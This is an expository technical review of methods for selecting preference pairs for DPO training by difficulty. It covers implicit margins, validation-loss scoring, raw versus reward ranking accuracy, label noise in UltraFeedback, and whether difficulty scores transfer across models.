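# Selecting preference pairs by how difficult they are for the model being trained

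## Preference pairs, DPO and the question of which pairs to keep

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Once a language model can follow instructions, developers use such pairs to train it towards the answers that people, or a stronger model used in their place, prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, trains the model directly on the pairs, without the separate reward model that older methods first train to score answers. Public collections range from a few thousand to several hundred thousand pairs, and there is a growing literature on whether developers should train on all of them. One group of methods selects pairs by difficulty, meaning how readily a model already ranks the chosen response above the rejected one.

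### Where the labels come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic procedure, in which two responses to each prompt are sampled from the starting model and a person judges which is better. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so much of the open data uses labels from a language model instead. The best-known dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

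To make a pair from four scored answers, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, took the highest-scored answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random instead of taking the lowest-scored answer because they wanted more variety and a more challenging training objective. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, describe the same dataset as pairing the highest score with the lowest, but Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues built it, so their account is more reliable. The difference matters for selection because the dataset includes, by design, some pairs in which the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one.

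### The loss and the implicit margin

DPO starts from an assumption about how labels arise, the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and a judge picks response $y_w$ over response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the logistic sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Older methods fit $r$ with a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the best model under that penalty has an exact formula, and turned the formula round to express the reward through the model:

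$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi(y|x)$ stands for the probability that the model gives to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that would be very expensive to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and the two responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit margin $m$, and the DPO loss on a pair is a function of it and nothing else:

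$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\theta$ is the weights being trained. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is the log-probability of a response under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The loss on a dataset is the average over its pairs. The margin is called implicit because it comes from the language model's own probabilities. An external margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, where the scores come from a separate reward model or judge.

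The margin measures how log-probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, so it can be positive even when the rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −100, and training changes these to −110 and −105. The chosen response has gained 10 and the rejected one has lost 5, a difference of 15, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 1.5 and the loss is about 0.20. Yet the rejected response is still more probable. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks as labelled, therefore means little unless we know whether it was computed from raw probabilities or implicit margins.

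At the first step of DPO training, the model and its reference are identical, so every loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The implicit margins are all zero, so they can't be used to sort the pairs. Selection by implicit margin therefore needs a scorer, a model that has already had some preference training. In many studies, the scorer is a different model from the trainee, the model that will learn from the selected pairs.

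Beta controls how far the trainee may drift from the reference model. To reach a margin of 1.5 with $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios must move 15 apart; with $\beta = 0.01$ they must move 150 apart. Training with a low beta therefore keeps widening the gap on a pair well past the point where a high beta would have nearly stopped. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO has no separate penalty term for drift and instead applies the constraint through the reference model inside the loss. Tunstall and colleagues set beta to 0.1, while Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, set it to 0.01. Once a scorer is trained, multiplying its log-ratios by a different beta rescales all the margins without changing their order. A rule such as "take the lowest tenth" therefore still selects the same pairs, but a fixed cut-off such as "take everything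 below 1" does not.

### Three regions of margin

The loss falls steadily as the margin rises, so ranking pairs by one scorer's loss gives the reverse of ranking them by its margin. The line below gives the loss at five margins.

```
  ranked against                                 ranked as
    the label              near zero             labelled
<------|-----------|-----------|-----------|-----------|------>
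      -4          -2           0          +2          +4     margin
      4.02        2.13        0.69        0.13        0.02   loss
```

Easy pairs are on the right, where the scorer's ranking matches the label by a wide margin. Around zero, the scorer has hardly moved towards either response. On the left, it has moved strongly towards the response labelled rejected. A hard pair has a small or negative margin, and a misranked pair has a margin below zero. The borders between these regions are conventional. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) sorted each dataset by margin and took 2,000 pairs from each region: the most positive, the closest to zero and the most negative. Other authors use "hard" sometimes for pairs near zero and sometimes for pairs far to the left, which makes their claims easy to misread.

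Gao and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair under a scorer trained on other pairs from the same dataset. One of the easiest pairs asks for spaces between the words of a run-together sentence. The chosen response adds them, while the rejected one giggles and babbles in the voice of a toddler. A pair about 60% of the way from easiest to hardest asks for the sum of two long numbers, with an instruction to give only the equation. The chosen response has the right total, while the rejected one misreads the numbers and gets it wrong. One of the hardest pairs asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response only punctuates the line, while the chosen one also adds an unrequested paragraph of travel writing, and Gao and colleagues judge the label to be wrong. One such pair cannot show how common wrong labels are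 at the far left of the line, where the hardest pairs are, but it does explain why labels there are suspect.

### Why train on less than everything

One reason to train on only some of the pairs is to save computation. Qi and colleagues point out that datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, which take a lot of computing to train on. This argument is weaker for small models and medium-sized datasets. Tunstall and colleagues report that their training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors. Selection also requires computation, since Qi and colleagues' method runs two models over both responses of every pair before training begins. The saving matters more when the model being trained is much larger than the model used to score the pairs, or when a team will reuse one selection many times.

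Errors in the data are a stronger reason. Argilla, a data-annotation company, found answers in UltraFeedback that had the top score of 10 but highly negative written critiques. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 cases. According to Argilla, the pairs used for Zephyr relied on this faulty overall score, though Tunstall and colleagues refer to a mean score. When Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four separate ratings, the chosen response changed in about half of them. This does not mean that half of the old labels were wrong, because the top two of the four candidates may be almost equally good.

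Other checks compare the labels with a reward model's scores. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, found that a reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs in four open datasets, including UltraFeedback. Some of the remaining 20–30% may be labelled correctly, because reward models also make mistakes. The one that Cui and colleagues trained agreed with human labels 71% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, so disagreement on this scale is ordinary even when people did the labelling. Some of the disagreement also depends on what the scorer was trained to rate, since a label can be right by one standard and wrong by another. In *Helpful or Safe?*, two general-purpose reward models agreed with the UltraFeedback label on 73.0% and 74.6% of 500 random pairs, while a scorer trained to rate safety agreed on 45.2%, slightly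 below chance.

A smaller dataset can train a better model, whatever the true error rate. Djuhera and colleagues selected 190,000 pairs from five open datasets, keeping those with good prompts and labels that a reward model agreed with, and adjusting the balance of tasks. Their dataset was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the largest and best of the five. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 56.0 when trained on it and 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.1 and 59.6. An earlier, stricter selection of 170,000 pairs had improved the Llama model by only 0.2 points and made it worse at coding and instruction-following, until they added 20,000 pairs back. Their filters did not use the margins of the model being trained, and the final mix included pairs from datasets other than TuluDPO, so the experiment supports careful selection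 in general but does not show whether selecting by difficulty helps.

Researchers who select pairs by difficulty follow three incompatible rules. Qi and colleagues keep the hard pairs, those with the smallest implicit margins (including negative ones), arguing that the loss changes the model most on these pairs and so the model learns most from them. Gao and colleagues keep the easy pairs and drop those with the highest validation loss, arguing that a model of a given size cannot learn from examples beyond its capacity. A compromise rule keeps the pairs of middling difficulty. The reasoning is that the model has little left to learn from the easiest pairs, and that the hardest are too often mislabelled or too difficult for it to learn.

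When a single scorer ranks a dataset by difficulty, the hardest tenth and the easiest half share no pairs. Both can be good choices only if which pairs to keep depends on something besides difficulty, such as the scorer, the model being trained, the dataset or the test.

### The datasets and tests that recur

Most of the experiments use the same few datasets. The sizes below come from Qi and colleagues and from Cui and colleagues, except for the UltraFeedback-binarized split, which comes from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

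| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-binarized | The Zephyr pairs: general instructions, answers from many models, GPT-4 scores | 61,100 training and 2,000 test pairs |
| Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | A small mixed set that Gao and colleagues regard as high-quality | About 7,000 pairs |
| Anthropic HH | Assistant dialogues, with human choices of the more helpful or more harmless reply | 118,263 pairs in the helpful part |
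| TL;DR | Reddit posts with competing summaries, compared by people | 92,858 pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-Preference | Synthetic pairs, made for training reward models | 77,000 pairs |
| SHP | Stanford's collection of human preferences | 385,000 pairs |

Another figure for TL;DR, 123,169, is the number of Reddit posts with a human-written summary. These summaries are examples for a model to imitate, not comparisons between two summaries.

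AlpacaEval 2 is the usual test of the finished chat model. The model answers 805 prompts, and a judge, normally a version of GPT-4, compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins. These judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the difference in length. A selection rule that happens to favour pairs with long chosen responses can raise the raw win rate without improving the answers, so the two figures need to be read together. The original AlpacaEval used the same prompts but compared answers with those of a much weaker model, text-davinci-003, and its scores are far higher. Zephyr won 90.6% on the original, whereas Deng and colleagues report 22.6% on version 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later model of similar size.

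Arena-Hard works in the same way, with an older GPT-4 as the opponent and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. RewardBench instead gives a reward model pairs in which the better response is already known, in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and measures how often the model scores that response higher. Qi and colleagues use it because they train reward models as well as chat models on their selected pairs. A RewardBench score is therefore evidence of how well the pairs train a reward model, and only indirect evidence of how well they would work for DPO.

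## Scoring how hard each pair is

Every implicit margin is zero before training, so a difficulty score has to come from somewhere else. One option is to compute margins with a copy of the model being trained that has had a little preference training, or with a different model already trained on preferences. Another is to use the raw probabilities that the starting model gives to the two responses, since these already vary from pair to pair.

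### The implicit margin as a procedure

Qi and colleagues usually score pairs with a Llama-3 model that has already been through several rounds of DPO, using the checkpoint from before those rounds as the reference model. Computing a margin takes four forward passes per pair, one for each model on each response. They then usually keep the tenth of the pairs with the lowest margins. On the Skywork pairs, scoring, selection and DPO training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on the full dataset. Training on a tenth of the data should take about 13 minutes, so scoring probably took most of the 83 minutes.

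Deng and colleagues instead warm up a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by training it with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. For every pair in the dataset, they then compare the trained model with the version from before that training. They leave beta out of the margin calculation, so their "near zero" group, with margins between −1 and 1, would run from −0.1 to 0.1 if they included a beta of 0.1. Margins in their datasets bunch around zero, so a small scoring error there can move a pair far in the ranking.

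Three invented pairs show how the numbers combine when beta is 0.1.

| Pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Difference | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | −8 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| B | +3 | +2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| C | −10 | +15 | −25 | −2.5 | 2.579 |

Pair A is easy. On pair B, training has raised the probability of both responses by nearly the same amount. On pair C, it has made the chosen response less probable and the rejected one more probable. A rule that takes the lowest margins first, as Qi and colleagues specify, selects C and then B. A rule that takes the margins closest to zero first selects B first and C last. The margin also doesn't measure how far each response's probability moved. Pair B would have the same margin if its log-ratios were −49 and −50, even though both responses would have become far less probable.

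### Learned step and validation loss

Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether some pairs are hard in a stable way or only look hard in a particular training run. Their first score, the learned step, is the point in training after which a model reliably ranks a pair as labelled. If $m_t$ is the pair's implicit margin after $t$ updates, then

$$\text{learned step} = \min\{\,t_0 : m_t > 0.4 \text{ for every } t > t_0\,\}$$

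The words "for every" exclude a pair that crosses the threshold and later falls back. Gao and colleagues calculate the score only on held-out pairs. On training pairs, the learned step would partly depend on when each pair appeared in the data. With their beta of 0.01, a margin of 0.4 means the two log-ratios differ by 40 and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513.

They then took 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback-binarized and trained each of four models, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the training data. The learned steps in these 40 runs ranged from 1 to 948. The models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run, despite the different training data and random seeds.

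This is good evidence that when a pair is learned depends on the pair and its dataset rather than on chance in a single run, but it doesn't explain why some pairs are learned late. If a pair's labels are reversed, the rest of the dataset will teach each model the opposite ranking, so the pair will be learned late in all 40 runs. A pair that requires arithmetic beyond the models' ability could be learned late just as consistently.

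The learned step is also too expensive for selection, because it requires testing the model after every update. For 300 pairs and 948 updates that already means about 570,000 passes over a response in each run. For the 61,100 training pairs of UltraFeedback-binarized it would mean about 116 million. Gao and colleagues therefore use validation loss as a cheaper substitute:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
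2. Train one copy of the starting model with DPO on the first half, and another on the second half.
3. Compute each pair's DPO loss under the copy that did not train on it.
4. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

The procedure trains six scorers, each on half the data. Together they need as much training as three runs on the full dataset, all before the trainee's own training begins. This takes far more compute than the four forward passes Qi and colleagues use, though the scorers are warmed-up copies of the trainee itself. Gao and colleagues found that using more scorers improved the final model's length-controlled win rate, and they settled on six as a compromise between win rate and compute.

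Averaged over runs, a pair's validation loss correlates closely with its learned step, at 0.9258, 0.9227, 0.9336 and 0.9283 for the four models. Averaging removes noise, so scores from a single run would probably agree less well. The correlations justify replacing the learned step with validation loss, which takes less compute. But because both scores come from the implicit margin on pairs the model has not trained on, their agreement is not independent evidence that a high-scoring pair is difficult in any everyday sense.

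An experiment by Deng and colleagues shows why the word needs care. They trained models on the pairs with the most negative margins, and the training loss fell about as fast as on the pairs with the most positive margins. The loss on pairs near zero fell more slowly and levelled off higher. By validation loss, the most negative pairs are the hardest in the dataset, yet a model that trains on them learns them quickly. What a high validation loss measures is how badly the *other* pairs prepare a model for this one. That can happen because the pair needs a skill the others don't teach, or because its label contradicts them. (Some methods that keep the middle of the range use the difference between two losses instead of a single loss.)

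### Two meanings of ranking accuracy

A positive margin can coexist with a wrong raw ranking, and pair A is an extreme case:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −132 | −92 | −40 |
| Trained model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Log-ratio | +12 | −8 | 20 |

Training has halved the rejected response's log-probability lead over the chosen response, from 40 to 20, but the trained model still gives the rejected response a probability about 500 million times higher.

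In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "ranking accuracy" for the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a raw probability as the rejected one, and "reward accuracy" for the share with a positive implicit margin. Pair A counts as a failure for ranking accuracy but a success for reward accuracy. They regard ranking accuracy as more important in practice, because a chat model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to another model's. For choosing training pairs, reward accuracy is usually the relevant measure, since the DPO loss is computed from the implicit margin.

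Chen and colleagues found low raw ranking accuracy in four publicly available preference-tuned models (Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma and Llama 2 Chat), each with about 7 billion parameters. The models scored below 60% on most common preference datasets. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection with several human votes per pair, they scored between 40% and 42%, worse than guessing.

Length is part of the reason. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it, and chosen responses are usually longer. Suppose the chosen response in pair A has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50. Dividing the trained model's log-probabilities by length gives −1.2 per token for the chosen response and −2.0 for the rejected one, so the chosen response ranks higher. With this correction, the four models scored 53% or 54% on AlpacaFarm. Chen and colleagues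 doubt that the corrected figure means much in practice, because nobody knows how to sample text from length-normalised probabilities.

They also calculated the raw accuracy a perfectly trained model would reach, given each pair's split of votes and the reference model's probabilities. The result depends on beta, and the median across the values they tried was 93% for Gemma and 99% for the other three. This ceiling is probably too high, since the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points needs an explanation.

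### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic HH dialogues, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. They grouped the pairs by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly by raw probability. The loss fell steadily and the implicit margins grew. But when the Pythia model reached its lowest loss on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start. Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs it already ranked correctly, and raw ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model had badly overfitted.

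The explanation follows from the loss in a few lines. Let $c$ be the rejected response's lead under the reference model, and let $\delta$ be the chosen response's lead under the model in training, both in log-probability:

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x), \qquad \delta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)$$

The implicit margin is then $m = \beta(\delta + c)$. The raw ranking is correct when $\delta \ge 0$, which is the same as $m \ge \beta c$. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the raw ranking is correct exactly when

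$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

DPO's loss measures progress from the reference model's starting point, so the loss needed to rank a pair correctly varies between pairs. If the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability, any loss of 0.693 or less makes the chosen response at least as probable as the rejected one. In pair A, $c$ is 40 and $\beta c$ is 4, so the loss must fall to 0.018. It is already low, at 0.127, but further progress is slow because DPO's gradient on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor starts at 0.5 for every pair. For pair A it has dropped to 0.12, and it will be 0.018 by the time the ranking reverses.

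The size of the obstacle depends on beta. At a beta of 0.01, pair A's ranking reverses once the loss falls to 0.513, where the gradient factor is still 0.40. Chen and colleagues' finding should therefore not be assumed to hold for DPO at every setting. A low beta also has risks. When Deng and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on 6,000 high-margin pairs for two epochs at a beta of 0.01, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell by more than ten points.

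The quantity $c$ also works as a difficulty score based on raw probabilities. Computing it takes two forward passes per pair through the starting model and no preference training. Chen and colleagues found that pairs with hard-to-learn scores were much longer than the easy ones, and that the easy ones generally had less ambiguous labels. This score and the implicit margin can rate the same pair differently. Pair A is easy by its margin, but its $c$ of 40 makes its raw ranking very hard to reverse.

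Deng and colleagues tested another score based on raw probabilities, which compares how much the prompt helps a model predict each response. They subtracted the rejected response's value from the chosen one's, selected 2,000 pairs from different parts of the range, and trained a 3B model on each selection. On TL;DR, the model trained on the most negative pairs was the best of the three, with a win rate of 55%, while the one trained on the most positive pairs won under 2%. On Anthropic HH, the pairs near zero produced the best model, with a win rate of 90%. Because the best part of the range differed between the datasets, the score is a poor guide to selecting pairs from a new one.

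A wrong raw ranking is not necessarily a fault in the finished model. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rates on 500 prompts and found that the two rose together early in training, while the model's weights were still close to the reference model's. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their main training experiments used a single dataset, although the inequality holds for any dataset.

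### Later replies

Later researchers have mostly accepted that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, but they disagree about what follows from this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *FocalPO* that training should give these pairs less weight. They multiplied the loss on each pair by $p^{0.05}$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label being right. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% with FocalPO and 48.2% with ordinary DPO, and a Mistral 7B model had 22.5% and 20.6%. Giving misranked pairs more weight instead produced worse results than ordinary DPO.

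These results help in choosing which pairs to train on, but they do not test Chen and colleagues' explanation. Chen and colleagues counted rankings by raw probability, whereas Liu and colleagues refer to uncorrected rankings that the implicit reward model made "prior to training". At that point every implicit margin is zero, so there are no such rankings. The new loss reduces the weight of pairs with negative implicit margins, so it would leave pair A almost untouched, although its raw ranking is wrong. The reduction is also fairly mild. For pair C, the gradient factor falls from 0.92 to 0.71, still well above the 0.45 for pair B. The opposite test, which gave misranked pairs more weight, used a much stronger factor, $1-p$, so the two experiments differ in strength as well as direction.

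*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) restates the explanation in terms of a fixed offset that the reference model adds to each pair, and concludes that a poor reference model weakens the gradient on the pairs it misranks. At the first step, though, the offset cancels exactly and the gradient factor is 0.5 on every pair. The factor shrinks only as the margin grows, and a misranked pair needs a larger margin before its raw ranking reverses.

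In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define the region that pair A occupies. It contains models that favour the chosen response more than the reference model does but still assign the rejected one a higher probability. They prove that the gradient weakens as a model in this region approaches the point where its ranking would reverse. They also show that DPO behaves like a ranking loss whose target for $\delta$ is the reference model's value, −40 for pair A. A model can easily exceed that target while the rejected response remains more probable.

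Yang and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw, and argue that in such cases DPO no longer pursues the same objective as the older method of reinforcement learning with a reward model. A formula from Chen and colleagues makes that stronger claim hard to accept. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers the chosen response, perfect training by *either* method ends at

$$\delta^* = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

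For pair A, $\delta^*$ is positive only if more than 98.2% of judges prefer the chosen response. With a smaller majority, even the ideal model ranks the rejected response higher, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model outweighs the preference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning gives the same ranking in these cases, and call it an optimal trade-off. Their remedy raises the margin that each pair must reach. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, its win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. Correcting raw rankings may therefore help a little, but DPO models can be good without it.

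### Length, ratings and reward models

Gao and colleagues checked whether difficulty just reflects long answers or close ratings, in which case a developer could sort by those and skip the scorers. They divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss, then compared the groups on the length of the chosen response, the difference in length between the two responses, GPT-4's ratings, and the scores of ArmoRM, a separate reward model. The difficult pairs tended to be longer and to have more negative reward-model margins, but the distributions overlapped heavily. They call the trends statistically insignificant because of the overlap, but that is the wrong test, since two groups can overlap heavily and still differ on average. Still, because of the overlap, none of these measures can replace validation loss for sorting individual pairs.

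Deng and colleagues also found minimal correlation between implicit margins and external margins from a strong 8B reward model on all four datasets they examined. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. Implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B model agreed closely, so noise in the small scorer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two kinds of margin seem to measure different things. A scorer trained on a dataset's own pairs learns whatever preferences that dataset contains, including habits of style, while an external reward model reflects the standards of its own training data. Results for selection by external margin therefore cannot be carried over to selection by implicit margin.

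Response length directly affects the implicit margin, so it needs separate treatment. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so longer responses can more easily have large positive or negative log-ratios. The obvious correction is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response, which can change the sign of the margin. Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of +12 over 400 tokens and the rejected one has +8 over 100. With a beta of 0.1, the raw margin is 0.4. Per token, the log-ratios are 0.03 and 0.08, so the margin is negative and the pair is misranked.

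Qi and colleagues tested whether the correction helps. They selected a tenth of the Skywork pairs in several ways, trained a reward model on each selection, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth by raw margin | 0.7588 |
| Lowest tenth by length-normalised margin | 0.7416 |
| Longest tenth | 0.7302 |
| Random tenth | 0.7189 |
| All pairs | 0.7812 |

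Normalising made the selection worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that longer responses carry more of the signal that a model learns from, and that normalising favours short responses with a few improbable tokens. The responses selected by raw margin averaged about 7% more tokens than those in the full dataset. Selecting the longest pairs regardless of margin gave a little over a quarter of the raw margin's advantage over random selection, so length explains at most part of the benefit. These are reward-model results on one dataset, with one reported score for each rule, and the difference of 0.017 between the raw and normalised versions is too small to establish whether normalising also hurts DPO.

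## Choosing the model that does the scoring

Every difficulty score comes from a model's probabilities, so the same pair can get different scores from different models. If different models give mostly similar scores, a developer can score a dataset once, using a small model or one trained by someone else, and reuse the scores to train any number of models. Otherwise, each model being trained needs its own scores, and producing them can take more computation than the training itself.

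### Evidence that scores transfer

Qi and colleagues separate the model that scores the pairs from the model being trained, so that a strong model can select data for a weaker one and several models can be trained on the same selection. To test whether the choice of scorer matters, they scored the Skywork pairs with three different models and trained a reward model on the hardest tenth according to each. Each reward model started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

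| Training data | RewardBench total | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tenth, Llama 3 scorer | 0.7588 | 0.7785 | 0.6138 |
| Hardest tenth, Gemma 2 scorer | 0.7485 | 0.7739 | 0.6143 |
| Hardest tenth, Tulu 3 scorer | 0.7502 | 0.7651 | 0.6098 |
| Random tenth | 0.7189 | 0.6425 | 0.6339 |
| All pairs | 0.7812 | 0.6885 | 0.8350 |

All three selections beat the random tenth by 0.03 or 0.04 overall. They also all score well above the full dataset on hard chat and below the random tenth on reasoning. The scorers therefore seem to pick similar kinds of pairs. Qi and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for all. But their experiment compares the finished reward models, and different pairs can produce equally good ones. The scorers are also less varied than they seem, since Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1.

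One of these results is evidence against matching the scorer to the model being trained. The reward model started from the same Gemma model that did the scoring, yet Gemma's selection did slightly worse than the other two. This comparison is confounded because the reference model was Gemma before any instruction tuning, so the margins reflect everything the model learned after pretraining. For DPO, Qi and colleagues used a Llama 3 scorer and a Llama 3.1 trainee, so their results give little evidence about transfer between model families.

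Deng and colleagues give better evidence, using DPO, that a small scorer can find useful easy pairs for a larger model of the same family. Since the margins from their 1B and 3B scorers agreed closely, they used the 3B scorer to select data for 8B Llama models. They trained on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the highest margins. The base model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.3%, compared with 12.3% when trained on 6,000 random pairs and 17.3% on the full dataset. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 29.7%, 22.7% and 28.6%. When they repeated the test on a version of UltraFeedback whose responses came from the 8B instruction-tuned Llama model, the selected pairs beat random pairs by 7.3 points for the base model and 2.2 points for the instruction-tuned model.

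They also trained models from other families on pairs selected by combining the 3B model's margins with those of an external reward model. Training on 6,000 pairs instead of the full dataset raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral 7B, from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 50.0% to 50.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B. The external reward model may account for much of the improvement, so we can't conclude from these gains that the implicit margins transferred.

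Gao and colleagues found, without using an external reward model, that versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma learned preference pairs in a consistent order. All the models had trained on UltraFeedback, however, so some of the agreement may come from the shared data.

### Evidence that the trainee matters

Gao and colleagues also tested directly whether one model's difficulty ordering works for another. They trained a 7B model on pairs ordered from easy to hard, once using its own validation losses and once using those of a 3B model. The 3B ordering helped moderately, but slightly less than the 7B model's own. They conclude that selection works better when it is tailored to the model being trained, though a small difference between two orderings is weak support for a general rule.

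Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They argue that the quality of a pair depends on the model, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. They selected UltraFeedback pairs separately for five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and three sizes of Pythia) and measured how much the selections overlapped. Models from the same family shared more pairs than models from different families.

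Pythia is the only family with more than one model in this comparison, and its models were also trained the same way. Zhang and colleagues updated all the weights of the Pythia models, but trained Llama and Qwen with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, at a learning rate 400 times higher. The extra overlap between the Pythia models could therefore come from the training method as much as from the family. The overlap also suggests that size matters less than either, because the largest Pythia model has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

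Their measure of overlap, the number of shared pairs divided by the size of the smaller selection, also needs a baseline. For two independent random selections, the average overlap equals the fraction of all pairs contained in the larger one. The selections for Llama and Qwen each contained 64% of the pairs, so random selections of the same size would overlap by about 0.64.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to whether one selection can serve several models. As a baseline, they selected 64% of the pairs by the gap between GPT-4's scores, which does not depend on the model being trained. On the AlpacaEval prompts, this raised Llama's win rate against its own starting model from 78.4% to 81.1% but left Qwen's at 63.8%. On Vicuna-Bench, a smaller set of 80 questions, Llama's win rate rose from 73.8% to 80.3% while Qwen's fell from 62.1% to 52.2%. The AlpacaEval results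 support the view that a selection can help one model and do nothing for another. The evidence that it can harm a model is weaker because it comes from Vicuna-Bench, where Qwen's ten-point drop amounts to about eight questions.

### Whether the findings conflict

Two scorers can rank a dataset similarly and still select different pairs, especially when the selection is small. This explains much of the disagreement. The table gives the expected overlap between the two selections if the scorers' margins follow a joint normal distribution.

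| Correlation between scorers | Hardest tenth in common | Easiest half in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 86% |

Real margins cluster more tightly around zero, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that selecting the hardest tenth of pairs depends more on the scorer than selecting the easiest half. The selections by Zhang and colleagues are also sensitive to the scorer, because a pair must fall in the middle range on two scores and can drop out by crossing any of four cutoffs.

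The best cut-off can also change with model size, even when the ranking of pairs stays roughly the same. Gao and colleagues compared which pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k were easy for Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. They counted the pairs with the lowest validation loss as easy, setting the share at 63.7% for the 3B model, 71.2% for the 7B model and 81.3% for the 14B model because win rates peaked at about those shares. Pairs that were easy for a smaller model were usually easy for a larger one.

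Part of this pattern follows from the cut-offs. Most pairs are easy for the 14B model, so 81% of the pairs that are easy for the 3B model would also be easy for the 14B model even if the two models' rankings were unrelated. The hard pairs are a better test of whether the rankings agree. If the rankings were unrelated, only 36% of the pairs that are hard for the 14B model would also be hard for the 3B model, compared with all of them if the rankings were identical.

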